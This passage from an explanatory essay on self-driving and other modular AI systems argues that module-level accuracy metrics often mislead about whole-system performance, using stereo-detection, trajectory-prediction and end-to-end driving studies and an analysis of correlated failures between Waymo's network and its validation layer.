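| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The car detectors probably got worse because most cars are fairly far away, where the new version's estimates were less accurate. The paper gives no margins of error, so drops of about one point could be partly chance, but the drop of nearly seven points for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance.

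It is also more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate. But the detector had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier data on distant ones seems to have made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the same detector only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new version raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. Detectors given the true disparities did much better than with either version, so better estimates can help a lot, but the average error was a poor guide to which estimates were better for these detectors.

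Adding parts can also cause failures. *The Regression Tax* (2026) reports tests of language-model agents given libraries of extra skills, in 18 combinations of agent and library. In total, the agents solved 553 tasks that they had failed before, but every library also made agents fail tasks that they had solved before, 324 in all.

Changes that are safe one at a time can also be harmful together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that revises itself in rounds. In one round it accepted seven changes, each safe by itself. Before that round it was better at recognising fakes than real images, but afterwards it recognised 94% of real images and only 72% of fakes. It had not recovered ten rounds later.

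### Why accuracies do not multiply

If two modules are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a system that needs both is right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Otherwise the figure is different. The table shows the possibilities for a chain, which needs both modules to be right, and for a backup arrangement, which needs only one.

| When the modules fail | Both right | At least one right |
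|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81% | 99% |
| Always on the same inputs | 90% | 90% |
| Never on the same input | 80% | 100% |

Shared errors help the chain and ruin the backup. They are also likely, because modules on the same car meet the same weather. Suppose one scene in ten is foggy, and each of two detectors is right in 98% of clear scenes and 18% of foggy ones. Each is then right in 90% of scenes overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both fail in

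$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 \approx 6.8\%$$

of all scenes, instead of the 1% that multiplication suggests.

Improving one module can also make the whole system worse if its errors no longer overlap with another module's. Suppose modules A and B fail on the same 10 inputs out of 100, so a chain that needs both is right on 90. Engineers then improve B until it fails on only 6 inputs, all of which A gets right. The chain now fails on 16 inputs, but someone testing the modules separately would see only that B had improved.

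Wies and colleagues' limit for chains of steps adds the error rates instead of multiplying the accuracies, so it still holds when errors are correlated. Two modules that each turn 10% of correct inputs into wrong outputs can together make at most 20% of the final answers wrong.

### Better predictions and worse driving

Modular self-driving systems usually have one module that predicts how other road users will move and another that plans the car's path. Researchers mostly compare prediction modules by how closely their predictions match recorded paths. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether closer predictions lead to better driving by running combinations of predictors and planners in 50 simulated scenes where the car had to interact with other road users, for instance while merging.

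The simple planner in the table uses only the most likely prediction for each road user, while the contingency planner prepares for several. The error is the average distance between the actual path and the best of up to six predicted paths. Driving scores run from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Prediction error | Score, simple planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
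| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Basic motion formulas | 1.5–2.9 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The predictor MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and slightly larger errors, yet the car drove at least as well with it. Formulas that extend each road user's present motion did as well as MTR with the simple planner but were the worst choice for the contingency planner, so the best predictor depends on the planner.

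Even with perfect predictions, the simple planner caused collisions in 12% of the scenes, so improving the prediction module could not have prevented those collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues also found that the simple planner seems to perform worse when predictions jump from one moment to the next. Autobot's predictions jumped the most of any trained predictor's, but the usual accuracy measures don't count this as an error.

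The exact ranking is uncertain because one collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points, and the other road users replayed recorded movements without reacting to the car. But *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) had already found a large gap between prediction accuracy and driving performance with two other planners.

Complete driving systems have a similar problem when researchers test them on recordings, where the car's choices don't affect what happens next. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the distance between planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with driving performance in a simulator. The UniAD system had one of the smallest path errors but the second-worst driving score. A different measure, based on factors such as collisions and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with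 simulator performance across eight systems. Testing a part in isolation can therefore be informative if the test measures what the whole system needs from it.

### Separate modules or one network for driving

End-to-end training addresses these problems directly by evaluating every part on the final result. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla trains its whole driving network this way, from camera inputs to steering and acceleration commands.

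Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that Tesla used to work with modules because they were easier to debug, but that the boundary between perception and planning was hard to define and important information got lost there. In one of Elluswamy's videos, a car ahead spins out, hits a barrier and bounces back into the lane. The Tesla starts braking while the other car is still moving out of its way. A planner that received only positions and speeds might not have braked then. Some judgements are also hard to write down as rules, such as whether to avoid a large puddle by crossing into an empty oncoming lane.

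In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) said that training one large network on all the data avoids "whack-a-mole", in which every repair breaks something else. Wu and colleagues partly agree. If the car detector's errors could adjust the disparity module, it would learn to be accurate where the cars are, but the pedestrian detector might need the opposite adjustment. Joint training may also be impractical when different companies supply the modules or update them on different schedules.

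Engineers who use an end-to-end system give up the chance to test or replace one part at a time. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, compares the designs for General Motors. Modular systems need less data, and engineers can inspect and certify each module separately, but they adapt poorly to new places and rare situations. Pure end-to-end systems adapt well if they have enough data, but they are hard to inspect and validate. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) similarly lists simplicity as a strength of end-to-end systems and lack of interpretability as a major weakness.

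A narrow interface also has the advantage of discarding misleading details. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of driving gives Tesla's network about two billion tokens of input, from which it has to produce two outputs, steering and acceleration. With that much input, a network could learn to brake because tree branches are shaking. A planner that receives only a list of road users and their positions can't learn to do this, because the list leaves out the branches, but it also leaves out useful details such as the first signs of a skid.

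Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, rejects both systems made of many specialised modules and pure end-to-end systems. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the older, modular approach "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems don't meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Axios points out that strict standards favour a company with a long head start, and considers the debate open.

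The companies' safety figures don't show how much the choice of architecture matters. Elluswamy says, based on 10 billion miles, that driving with Tesla's system is twice as safe as driving manually. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. But most Teslas have a person at the wheel who can take over, and the two companies' cars also use different sensors and maps and drive on different roads.

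Modular and end-to-end designs overlap in practice. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, so a network with modules can qualify. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network with one module that combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, a second that interprets unusual scenes, and a third that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. Training corrections pass back through all three.

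Waymo's modules pass each other long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. They also produce outputs people can read, such as objects and the layout of the road, so engineers can check whether the first module has found every object in a scene. The General Motors design has readable outputs too. Mobileye's *Compound AI* uses the same name for a design closer to the older approach, with several specialised models whose outputs the system coordinates. Tesla's network can also report vehicles and traffic lights or explain a decision in words, and its engineers use these outputs for debugging.

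These readable outputs are a useful compromise, but a correct list of objects doesn't prove that the path planner used it. In the Waymo and General Motors designs, the planner receives the unlabelled numbers as well as the list. The car could list a pedestrian and fail to brake, or brake for a pedestrian missing from the list. Elluswamy said in 2025 that only the control commands matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary. Even a proof that the list is always right would cover only part of what the planner receives. Developers could fix this by passing on only the list, but they would then lose the information that joint training was meant to preserve.

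Waymo addresses this with a separate validation layer, which checks every path the network proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Like the runtime monitors for aircraft, it can block a bad decision even if no one understands how the network reached it. But it adds less protection if its errors are correlated with the network's. Suppose the network proposes a path into a pedestrian once in a million trips, and the layer misses one such path in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a billion trips. But if the network proposed the path because it had not detected the pedestrian, and the layer relies on the network's list of objects, the layer will miss the pedestrian too, and the rate could be close to one in a million.

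Waymo calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description it says the network's readable outputs support validation in the car. It also says the module that generates the paths produces signals for checking them. Waymo doesn't report in either post how often the network and the layer fail together.
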